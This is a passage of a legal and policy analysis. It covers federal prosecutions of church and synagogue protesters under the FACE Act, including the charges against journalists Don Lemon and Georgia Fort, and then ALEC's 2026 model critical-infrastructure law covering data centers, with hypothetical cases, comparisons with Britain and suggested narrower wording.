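His remark about the protest's purpose is harder to interpret, because he may have been either endorsing the distress it caused or explaining it to viewers. A jury could reasonably want to hear the whole exchange, but under either interpretation the remark does not show that he obstructed anyone.

Lemon and Fort asked the court in August to dismiss their charges. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and 45 news organizations supported them in a brief, arguing that the two statutes would be unconstitutionally vague and overbroad if prosecutors could use them against journalists who ask questions in public spaces (Reporters Committee's *United States v. Lemon* (2026)). That argument is weaker than the factual defense because the church was not a public space, courts have upheld both statutes against First Amendment challenges,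 and the conspiracy law requires a specific intent that real newsgathering would lack. But the brief is right about the practical danger, since federal prosecutors have traditionally protected reporters at protests by choosing not to charge them, and no court can force them to continue.

According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Georgia Fort stands up for journalists*, Fort's case was still pending on November 13, and she has also been the subject of secret subpoenas. An investigation like that can limit a reporter's work even if she is never convicted, since sources may stop confiding in someone whose records the government is seeking. Fort is still working, and is making a video series with press freedom groups about other journalists who have faced threats, arrest or violence. Her prosecution has made her more outspoken about press freedom, though it may have hindered some of her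 usual reporting.

### The claim of vindictive prosecution

Lemon also argues that the government charged him as punishment for criticizing the president (ABC News' *'Vindictive motivations'* (2026)). To win in the Eighth Circuit, he has to show that this was the sole purpose of the charges. Defendants almost never have direct evidence of that, but Lemon has some. Trump, whom he has criticized for years, called him a "sleazebag" and a "washup" after the arrest. The White House also posted a doctored photo of Levy Armstrong on X.

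These statements show hostility, but the court needs evidence that hostility led to the charges. Dhillon's wish to arrest everyone who took part weakens Lemon's claim, since a department that charges dozens of little-known people has not obviously singled out a celebrity. It fits better with other defendants' broader claim that the government is punishing the protest for its message. The weak evidence against Lemon helps him, because prosecutors would ordinarily decline such a case and their decision to bring it needs some other explanation.

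The defendants accused the administration of targeting them unfairly (MPR News, *Cities Church defendants file dozens of motions challenging charges*, 2026). The court scheduled four hearings in early November on more than five dozen motions. On November 9, journalists Don Lemon and Georgia Fort were still asking the court to dismiss the case (Hoggard, *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest case*, 2026). The press had reported no ruling by early December.

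### The protest at the West Orange synagogue

The New Jersey case began on November 13, 2024, when pro-Palestinian protesters and pro-Israel counterprotesters clashed outside an event at Congregation Ohr Torah in West Orange. The event promoted property in Israeli settlements. According to *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law against protesters* (Singh, 2026), organizers had billed it as both a spiritual service and a real estate fair.

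In September 2025, the Justice Department sued pro-Palestinian activists, accusing them of intimidating people who attended the event. It sought damages and a court order against them. Higgins reported six defendants, including the New Jersey branch of American Muslims for Palestine. The department sued people on only one side of the clash, which the statute partly explains. It covers people who use force to interfere with worshippers, and counterprotesters who came to support the event presumably had no such aim.

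Judge Katharine Hayden dismissed the suit at the start of October 2026. She repeatedly distinguished expression that is merely unwelcome or offensive from violence and threats of violence. On the government's theory, she wrote, "every push, shove, brawl, or forceful conduct" at a protest near a synagogue would automatically violate the Act. Under her ruling, the government must connect force used at such a protest to an intentional attempt to injure, intimidate or interfere with someone who is there to worship.

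That reading is sensible. Two people who fight over a sign on the sidewalk may both be guilty of assault, but neither has necessarily tried to stop anyone from praying. A protester who shoves a man to keep him from reaching the synagogue door has done what the Act forbids. If the Act also covered the sidewalk fight, the federal government could turn any scuffle at a tense demonstration into a civil rights case against whichever side it chose.

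The ruling leaves worshippers with protection. Hayden gave the government 30 days to file an amended complaint, which would need to identify which defendant used force or threats, against whom, and with what aim. The government could use the real estate fair to show a link to interstate commerce, but the more the event looked like a property sale, the more easily the protesters could argue that they had interrupted business rather than worship.

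Hayden's decision doesn't bind the judge in St. Paul, and the cases differ in ways that help each side. The Minnesota protesters were inside a sanctuary during a service, so prosecutors can more easily argue that they intended to disturb worship. But the indictment describes no shoving and depends much more on obstruction and congregants' fear. Prosecutors also have an easier task at this stage, because a civil plaintiff must allege enough facts to make a claim plausible, while an indictment usually has to do little more than state the elements of the crime and give the defendants fair notice.

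### Whether the department applies two standards

Critics say the department narrowed its use of the Act against abortion opponents while expanding it against opponents of the administration. Part of this criticism is plainly true. The Minnesota case does not clearly involve any of the grave harms that would justify a new abortion-related case under the Mizelle memo. Trump said the clinic blockaders he pardoned "should not have been prosecuted." A year later, his Justice Department charged the church protesters under the FACE Act and with conspiracy against rights, the same combination that had led to the blockaders' longest sentences.

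Suppose 38 people walk into an abortion clinic's waiting room, chant for twenty minutes, block some patients' way and leave, and one patient sprains a wrist. Under the memo, federal prosecutors would normally leave the case to local police. If the same people did this in a church, they could face 20 years in prison. The difference does not come from the Act's text, which gives clinics and places of worship the same protection and the same penalties.

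The department argues that its predecessor overused the law's protection of clinics and neglected its protection of worshippers. Congress included worshippers in 1994, but no administration brought a case under that provision for three decades, even after vandals attacked hundreds of Catholic churches. The department can also point out that Biden's prosecutors had already used the conspiracy charge against clinic blockaders. People who defended the charge then cannot consistently call it illegitimate in principle when prosecutors use it to protect a church. They can argue that the facts are different, because the Washington blockaders chained themselves together inside a clinic, while congregants at Cities Church could leave through several doors.

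The provision's history of neglect justifies bringing worship cases, but not starting with these two. The department could have looked for a case with stronger facts, such as one in which someone barricaded a church or mosque or threatened the people inside. One of the cases it chose failed at the first legal test, and the other included reporters among the defendants.

Some facts also complicate the claim that the department simply uses the Act to help its allies. Abortion opponents are among those allies, yet by April 2026 the department had brought no new cases over attacks on pregnancy centers. The worship provision protects every religion, and a later administration could use the precedents set in Minnesota to defend a mosque or a church that shelters migrants. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, although the defendants in both were protesting policies that the administration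 supports.

The policy is therefore a double standard, but the defendants would still struggle to prove selective prosecution in court. They would most obviously compare themselves with people who have blocked clinics since January 2025 and whom federal prosecutors, following the memo, did not prosecute. But a judge might decide that a clinic and a church service are too different to compare, or that an administration may choose which half of a statute to emphasize. The claim would be much stronger if supporters of immigration enforcement shouted down a service at a church that shelters migrants and the department knew who they were and did nothing.

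## The 2026 model law that lists data centers

ALEC, the group that turned Oklahoma's 2017 pipeline law into a template for other states, approved a model law in July 2026 that names data centers. The *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* would create state crimes of unauthorized entry, drone intrusion, hacking, theft, damage and sabotage at a long list of facilities.

### Who wants special protection for AI sites

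ALEC adopted the Act alongside policies meant to help data centers grow. It reported that members approved 74 policies at the meeting. ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord* opposes outright bans and moratoria on data centers, but also calls for the companies that cause electricity costs to pay them. The Project-First Incentives Act would deny large state incentives to employers who sign community benefits agreements, in which a developer typically promises local groups jobs, money or other help. A state that adopted both acts would raise the penalties for trespassing at a data center and discourage the use of these agreements to settle disputes about it.

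No AI lab appears to have asked publicly for special criminal penalties for trespassing or protesting at its sites. Oil companies, by contrast, openly promoted the pipeline laws. Mark Weatherford of the chipmaker NVIDIA spoke at ALEC's meeting about the growth of AI, but that is not a request for a criminal law. AI companies might still be working through trade groups, but critics who say the industry wrote this model law have not yet shown that it did.

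Investors have been more open about their fears. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, asked at a conference on May 5, 2026, how the industry would protect data centers costing $50 billion or more, and raised the possibility of "domestic terrorism using a $3,000 drone." He was talking about physical defenses, not longer sentences for protesters. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers* reported his remarks and noted that a BlackRock consortium had agreed to buy a data center company.

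### Private defenses against drones

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, both Republicans, have proposed the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, which would let owners of approved facilities jam a drone's signals, catch it in a net, shoot it down or use a directed-energy weapon. A private guard who shoots down a drone today risks federal prosecution for destroying an aircraft. The Senate bill also covers training and funding, according to *New Senate Bill Targets Drone Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (McNabb, 2026).

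The bill has no fixed list of sectors. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the Department of Homeland Security could, after consulting the Department of Energy, designate large AI data centers as high-risk sites because of their energy use and their importance to the economy or national security. Van Epps mentioned chemical plants, electrical substations and water treatment plants when explaining the need for the bill.

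The federal *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let owners of critical infrastructure detect, identify, monitor and track drones. Under the 2026 bill, a company's guards could also destroy them.

Cotton said guards could act only against a "credible threat" to the facility. The meaning of that phrase matters to anyone who films a data center from the air, because a guard cannot easily tell whether a small drone carries a camera or a bomb. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the bill would give a "sovereign enforcement power" to companies with profit motives and little public accountability. Her objection is strongest when a guard makes a mistake, because constitutional limits on police do not usually apply to private employees. But there is a real case for trained defenders on site,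 because an explosive drone can reach a building before the police do. Van Epps said the Department of Homeland Security would control who could use the technology and how.

### What state laws already cover

No state criminal statute appears to list data centers by name. Louisiana's comes closest, since legislators added data network facilities to it in 2024. West Virginia's *House Bill 3504* (2025) lists 23 categories of facility and Alabama's *SB54* (2025) lists 25, but neither names data centers. Alabama's list is not exhaustive, so a prosecutor could argue that a large data center meets the law's general definition of a vital asset. A defendant would answer that people should not have to guess which buildings a criminal law covers.

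Kansas and North Carolina have also changed their laws recently. Broadband Breakfast's *Kansas Declares Broadband Critical Infrastructure, Boosts Legal Protections* describes a 2025 law that makes trespassing at a broadband facility a misdemeanor, or a felony if the trespasser intends damage or interference. The North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* made damaging critical infrastructure a more serious felony, with mandatory restitution, effective December 1, 2026.

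Critical infrastructure status can bring duties as well as protection. MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025) notes that people largely consider data centers critical infrastructure because of the services they provide, and that this status can subject the facilities to stricter government oversight. ALEC's draft includes the protection but no duties.

That draft appears to draw on Louisiana's newest law. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 804 (HB 429)* (2026), flying a drone over critical infrastructure or hacking its electronics has counted as unauthorized entry since August 1, punishable by up to five years in prison. Unauthorized entry to any listed facility, not only an oil field, can now also count as terrorism if the offender intends to coerce the public or the government. The sentence is then five to 20 years at hard labor.

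ALEC's draft has the same penalty range for terrorism where a state has no penalty of its own, and its wording on hacking is close to Louisiana's. Its suggested prison terms for theft match those Louisiana repealed in the same 2026 act. Louisiana's legislators acted before ALEC voted, so the draft probably borrowed from Louisiana.

No state appears to have taken up the ALEC version yet. ALEC approved it after most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions, and most will meet again in January 2027. The political climate has turned against the data center industry. Bernard found that even many of the newer bills offering incentives were meant partly to reduce data centers' harms.

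### What the draft would make criminal

The full text on ALEC's website is marked as a draft for members to debate, and the list of adopted policies includes only its summary. The final version may therefore differ, and the draft looks unfinished. Its title mentions restitution, civil remedies and exceptions, but its sections contain none of these. The entry for nuclear plants refers to Section 14, although the draft ends at Section 12.

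| Offense | What it covers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized entry | Knowingly entering or staying in an enclosed or marked restricted area without authority, getting past a lock, or lying to get in | Misdemeanor. Felony if the person intends theft, damage, sabotage or spying on security, carries a weapon or a tool for disabling equipment, causes serious harm, or has a prior conviction under the Act |
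| Drone use | Flying a drone without authority to enter a restricted area, spy, drop objects or interfere with operations | Misdemeanor. Felony if it endangers life or causes a major interruption or loss |
| Technological interference | Maliciously accessing or disrupting computers, cameras or control systems | Felony |
| Theft | Taking or receiving property or nonpublic information | Felony, with suggested maximums of 15 or 20 years |
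| Damage | Knowingly damaging, defacing, disabling or altering property | Felony |
| Sabotage | Damage and some other acts intended to obstruct operations | More serious felony |

The draft does not define "data center" or set a minimum size for one. It covers food processors only if their disruption "could materially affect the food supply," but sets no such condition for data centers, so a prosecutor could argue that a small company's server building qualifies. The draft also omits data center construction sites, where many current disputes are taking place. A state agency could add new classes of facility by rule if it gave written findings.

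The law also lists government facilities, so it could apply to council meetings. Darren Blanchard, the Oklahoma farmer arrested for speaking past his three minutes, faced an ordinary trespass charge. In a state with ALEC's law, a prosecutor could argue that a speaker who refuses to leave a council chamber is staying in a critical infrastructure facility without authority. A defendant could respond that the clause covers only premises behind a fence or similar barrier, or areas closed to the public.

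Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026) added government facilities to the state's own list, and refusing to leave a listed facility is a felony there. The Fifth Circuit has read the Louisiana law narrowly to exclude public property that is open to the public, which should protect most people at a public meeting. It is less clear whether that reading protects a speaker whom the council has validly ordered to leave.

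Three other provisions could turn a minor offense into a serious one:

- **Defacement.** The damage clause has no minimum loss, so spray-painting a slogan on a data center's wall would be a felony. West Virginia's felony requires more than $2,500 in damage.
- **Emergencies.** Any listed offense becomes a more serious felony if someone commits it during a declared emergency or disaster. The emergency need not have anything to do with the facility. If a governor declared a drought emergency, residents who walked past a "no entry" sign to protest a data center's water use could become felons.
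- **Terrorist intent.** An offense counts as terrorism if the offender specifically intends to influence government policy "by intimidation or coercion," even if the offense is simple entry.

The clause on organizations requires proof that an agent committed the crime within his authority and for the group's benefit, or that a senior manager "authorized, requested, commanded, ratified, or recklessly tolerated" it. The last phrase resembles a rule on corporate crime in the Model Penal Code. A company whose managers ignore illegal dumping should not escape liability by saying that nobody ordered it.

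Applied to an advocacy group, the phrase covers more conduct than the standard in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, under which leaders are liable for unlawful acts they authorized, directed or ratified. If the director of a safety group heard that a volunteer might bring bolt cutters to a rally and did nothing, that inaction could help convict the group of a felony under this clause.

### How it differs from the pipeline-era model

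The new draft covers many more kinds of conduct than ALEC's earlier *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act*, but it is narrower on two points that worried pipeline protesters.

| Point | Pipeline-era model | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Not listed, though telecommunications infrastructure is | Listed |
| Entry with no further aim | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor |
| Entry to "impede or inhibit operations" | Felony | Not a felony on that ground alone |
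| Drones, hacking and information | No separate crimes | Separate crimes |
| Organizations | A "conspirator" group pays a multiple of the individual's fine | No special fine, but liability for reckless tolerance |
| People who pay trespassers | May owe damages | No such clause |
| General exception for protest | None | None |

Dropping the conspirator fine and the felony for intending to impede operations removes two of the strongest objections to the older laws.

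### The chained doors

Suppose an activist chains the front doors of a working data center and sits in front of them. Wynd Kaufmyn did much the same at OpenAI's closed offices, and a San Francisco jury convicted her of misdemeanors.

A prosecutor using ALEC's draft would argue that chaining the doors "disables" them and is therefore felony damage. Because the activist meant to obstruct the facility's operation, the crime would be sabotage, a more serious felony. If the chain trapped workers inside, the prosecutor could add that the activist had created a foreseeable risk of death.

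Her lawyer would point out that "disables" appears in a list with "damages," "destroys" and "contaminates." Courts often interpret a word in a list by its neighbors, and the other three words describe harm to the object itself. A chained door works again once someone cuts the chain, and the servers never stopped. On this reading, her worst offense is unauthorized entry, and only if the doors were inside a fence or a marked restricted area.

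The defense has the better argument if all the exits but one stayed open. But the same list includes "removes," and removing an object need not harm it, so a court could side with the prosecutor. Courts are supposed to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, but many defendants would accept a plea bargain before a judge ruled on that question.

The terrorism clause might come up if she said she would stay until the county revoked the data center's permit. Blocking a company's door for an afternoon is a weak way to coerce a county, and the prosecutor would have to prove that she specifically intended coercion. Still, the possibility of a five-year minimum sentence would give the prosecutor strong leverage in plea talks.

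### The drone over the turbines

A neighbor who suspects that a data center is running more gas turbines than its permit allows might film them with a drone. Aerial evidence has mattered in a similar dispute. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published photographs showing 35 turbines at a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had applied for permits for 15.

The draft makes it a crime to fly a drone without authority for "surveillance of nonpublic security measures, access points, credentials, industrial processes, or operational systems." If "nonpublic" applies only to security measures, a person who films a facility's power generation by drone without the owner's permission is guilty, because generating power is an industrial process and filming it is surveillance.

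She would be acquitted if "nonpublic" applies to every item on the list, since turbines that anyone can see from the air are hardly nonpublic. She could argue that she had authority, because the draft defines authority to include a legal right and she was following federal flight rules. The draft also disclaims any attempt to regulate flight paths or navigable airspace.

Her reading is better, but if a court rejected it, the First Amendment would help her less than she might expect. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023), the Fifth Circuit upheld a Texas law that restricts using drones to film private property for surveillance.

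Her legal risk would vary greatly by state. In Louisiana, flying a drone over a fenced facility without permission can be a felony whatever the pilot's purpose. Wyoming's legislature passed a bill, *Enrolled Act No. 58* (2025), that would bar flying a drone over or near critical infrastructure to "intentionally photograph" it. StateScoop's *Missouri expands drone restrictions around critical infrastructure as World Cup starts* (2026) reported that Missouri's governor signed wider drone limits in June. Alabama's drone felony applies only when a trespasser's drone has a weapon, explosive or ammunition attached, so it would not cover her.

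ALEC's draft lets a company bring down a drone only as federal law permits. The Cotton and Van Epps bill would create that permission for designated sites.

### The leaked security assessment

Suppose an employee copies an internal assessment that found outsiders could break into a data center's control system. Managers have ignored it, so she gives the copy to a reporter. The draft defines "critical infrastructure information" as information not customarily public about a facility's security, vulnerability, configuration, location, operation or control. The assessment qualifies, and figures on the cooling system's water use might too.

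Theft under the draft requires either intent to deprive the owner of the information's "use or benefit" or knowledge or reason to believe that the information was stolen. The prosecutor would argue that secrecy was part of the benefit and that she destroyed it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a fraud case about a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who leaked his columns to traders, the Supreme Court treated confidential business information as property that its owner has a right to use exclusively. The draft counts restoration costs toward the value of the theft, so if the company spent $25,000 replacing credentials and equipment, the suggested maximum sentence would be 20 years.

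The defense would answer that the company still has its assessment and can use it as before. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat bootleg recordings as stolen goods, partly because someone who copies a work does not take away the owner's control of the original. The employee also wanted the company to fix the problem, not to lose anything.

She is in more danger than the activist or the drone pilot, because the drafters expressly made information something a person can steal. If copying never counted as theft, that part of the clause would have very little effect. The draft has no exception for whistleblowers, and the finding that favors journalism does not mention sources. Federal law is much narrower. Under a 2002 statute protecting security information that companies give the government, the criminal penalty for disclosure applies to federal officials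 and is at most a year in prison.

The reporter might also face a theft charge for receiving a document that he had "reason to believe" was stolen, but he would have a strong constitutional defense. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had no part in recording it.

### The protections in the draft

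In its summary, ALEC promises to preserve protections for lawful protest, journalism and labor activity. The legislative findings state that such activity should not be criminal "merely because" it occurs near critical infrastructure. Judges consult findings when a statute is ambiguous, so this one would help the drone pilot. It would help the activist at the doors less, because that activist was on the property, and it cannot override a clear prohibition.

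One operative clause provides that protest, civil disobedience or reporting does not establish terrorist intent without proof of the specific intent and a prohibited act. This would usefully stop a prosecutor from treating a banner or an arrest record as sufficient proof of terrorist intent, but the clause does not apply to any other felony in the draft.

Another clause protects people who provide legal services, medical help, news coverage, lodging or transportation, as long as they don't know that someone will use their help to commit an offense. It would protect a bus driver who takes protesters to a lawful rally. It might not protect a reporter who accepts advance notice of a blockade, as the journalists in the St. Paul church case allegedly did. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove that the reporter helped.

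### The case for the law

An attack on a data center could now hurt people far away, including hospital patients and anyone trying to reach emergency services. ALEC's findings state that ordinary trespass, theft and computer-crime laws "may not fully account for the heightened public danger." Stealing $900 of copper from a warehouse causes a $900 loss, but the same theft at a data center might disconnect thousands of customers. Dayton Murty of the cable company Charter, who supported the Kansas law, similarly said that cutting a broadband line can interrupt service as badly as damaging equipment that existing law protected.

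The draft also covers conduct that older trespass laws were not written for, such as dropping a device from a drone or taking over a cooling system from another country. Its heaviest penalties depend largely on danger to life, major interruptions, foreign direction or terrorist intent. Supporters can fairly say that entering a marked site without aggravating circumstances remains a misdemeanor.

Workers also deserve protection. The attacks on two homes in April 2026 show that a few opponents of AI and data centers are willing to use violence, although ALEC's draft would not have covered either home.

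As with the pipeline laws, the weakness in this case is that existing law already punishes most of what supporters fear. Hacking a protected computer, for example, is a serious federal crime. Louisiana's *RS 14:61.1* allows up to 15 years in prison for damaging critical infrastructure, and up to 20 if a threat to life or a disruption of operations is foreseeable. A new law could still fill the gap that activists exposed by closing pipeline valves without breaking them, but making repeat trespass or a painted slogan a felony adds little safety.

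### Britain's two lists

Britain treats protecting data centers and punishing protesters as separate matters. In September 2024 the government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure. The designation gave operators closer support from officials and the security agencies in planning for attacks and outages, but it created no new crime.

The protest offense comes from the Public Order Act 2023, which applies in England and Wales. Section 7 makes it a crime to interfere with the use or operation of "key national infrastructure," with a maximum of 12 months in prison. The Act's list covers roads, railways, airports, harbors, oil and gas facilities, power stations and newspaper printing plants, but not data centers. A defendant can argue that she had a reasonable excuse, and the Act exempts trade disputes.

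The Act is still harsh on peaceful protest. In December 2023 a court jailed Stephen Gingell for six months after he pleaded guilty to joining a slow climate march along a London road for about half an hour. Ministers can also add to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval. In late 2025 they proposed adding life sciences sites, which animal rights activists had targeted. A future government could add data centers the same way.

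Someone who chained a data center's doors in England might be prosecuted even if no listed site were nearby. The 2023 Act also created an offense of "locking on," which covers attaching one object to another in a way that could cause serious disruption. The offense applies on any kind of property and carries a maximum sentence of about six months. American legislators could learn from the separation of the two lists, since a government can help data centers prepare for sabotage without also deciding how long to jail protesters. They should be more careful about copying the protest offense.

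### Narrower wording

A state that wants to protect data centers could keep most of ALEC's draft and change the clauses that most affect protest and disclosure.

| Clause in the draft | Narrower version | Who would still face serious charges |
|---|---|---|
| Any "data center" | Sites above a stated size whose failure would interrupt an essential service | People who attack large cloud or AI sites |
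| Felony for a second unauthorized entry, or for entry during an emergency | Felony only for intent to damage or tamper, or for endangering someone | Saboteurs and armed intruders |
| "Disables" property | Physically changes it or operates it without permission | People who shut down power or cooling |
| Drone "surveillance" of industrial processes | Scouting for a planned crime, dropping objects or carrying weapons | Attackers and their scouts |
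| Theft of information | Disclosure meant to help someone attack or break in | Insiders who sell access codes |
| "Recklessly tolerated" | Authorized, directed or ratified | Groups that plan crimes |

Some lawmakers have already written language like this. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3093*, a critical infrastructure bill, would require intent to damage, destroy or tamper for its trespass offense. Florida's 2024 law covers most sites only if the owner has tried to keep people out with measures such as fences, guards or signs, according to the Florida Senate. In a 2025 cybersecurity bill, British ministers proposed regulating data centers of at least one megawatt, or ten if they serve only their owner.

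West Virginia keeps trespass without damage a misdemeanor, punishable by up to one year in jail, even if the trespasser wants to stop operations. The law's trespass penalties do not apply to people monitoring compliance with public or worker safety laws. This exception is more useful than a general promise to respect free speech because it names an activity that the law might otherwise punish. A similar clause for data centers could protect an employee who reports a danger to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, provided she leaves out access codes and other details that would mainly help an intruder.

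Blockades need a separate penalty. If the state removes them from the sabotage clause without replacing it, the only penalty for keeping a company's staff out may be a small trespass fine. The FACE Act's six-month cap on prison time for a first peaceful obstruction is a workable standard. The state should also require someone with authority over the property to warn protesters and give them time to leave, unless the protesters are endangering people. It should bar prosecutors from using a conspiracy charge to exceed the cap, as they did against the Washington clinic blockaders. A requirement to publish the number of arrests, charges and convictions each year would help legislators see how police and prosecutors use the law.

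Better procedures for approving data centers could lead to fewer confrontations. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act in the first week of December 2026. Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, reported that the bill would require developers to get a federal permit, disclose their expected power and water use, and cover the costs their projects created. Nearby residents could comment before officials decided on the permit.

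That would address the secrecy that angered people in Claremore. It would do little for members of Stop AI, because officials at a permit hearing about water and electricity cannot decide whether anyone should be building advanced AI.
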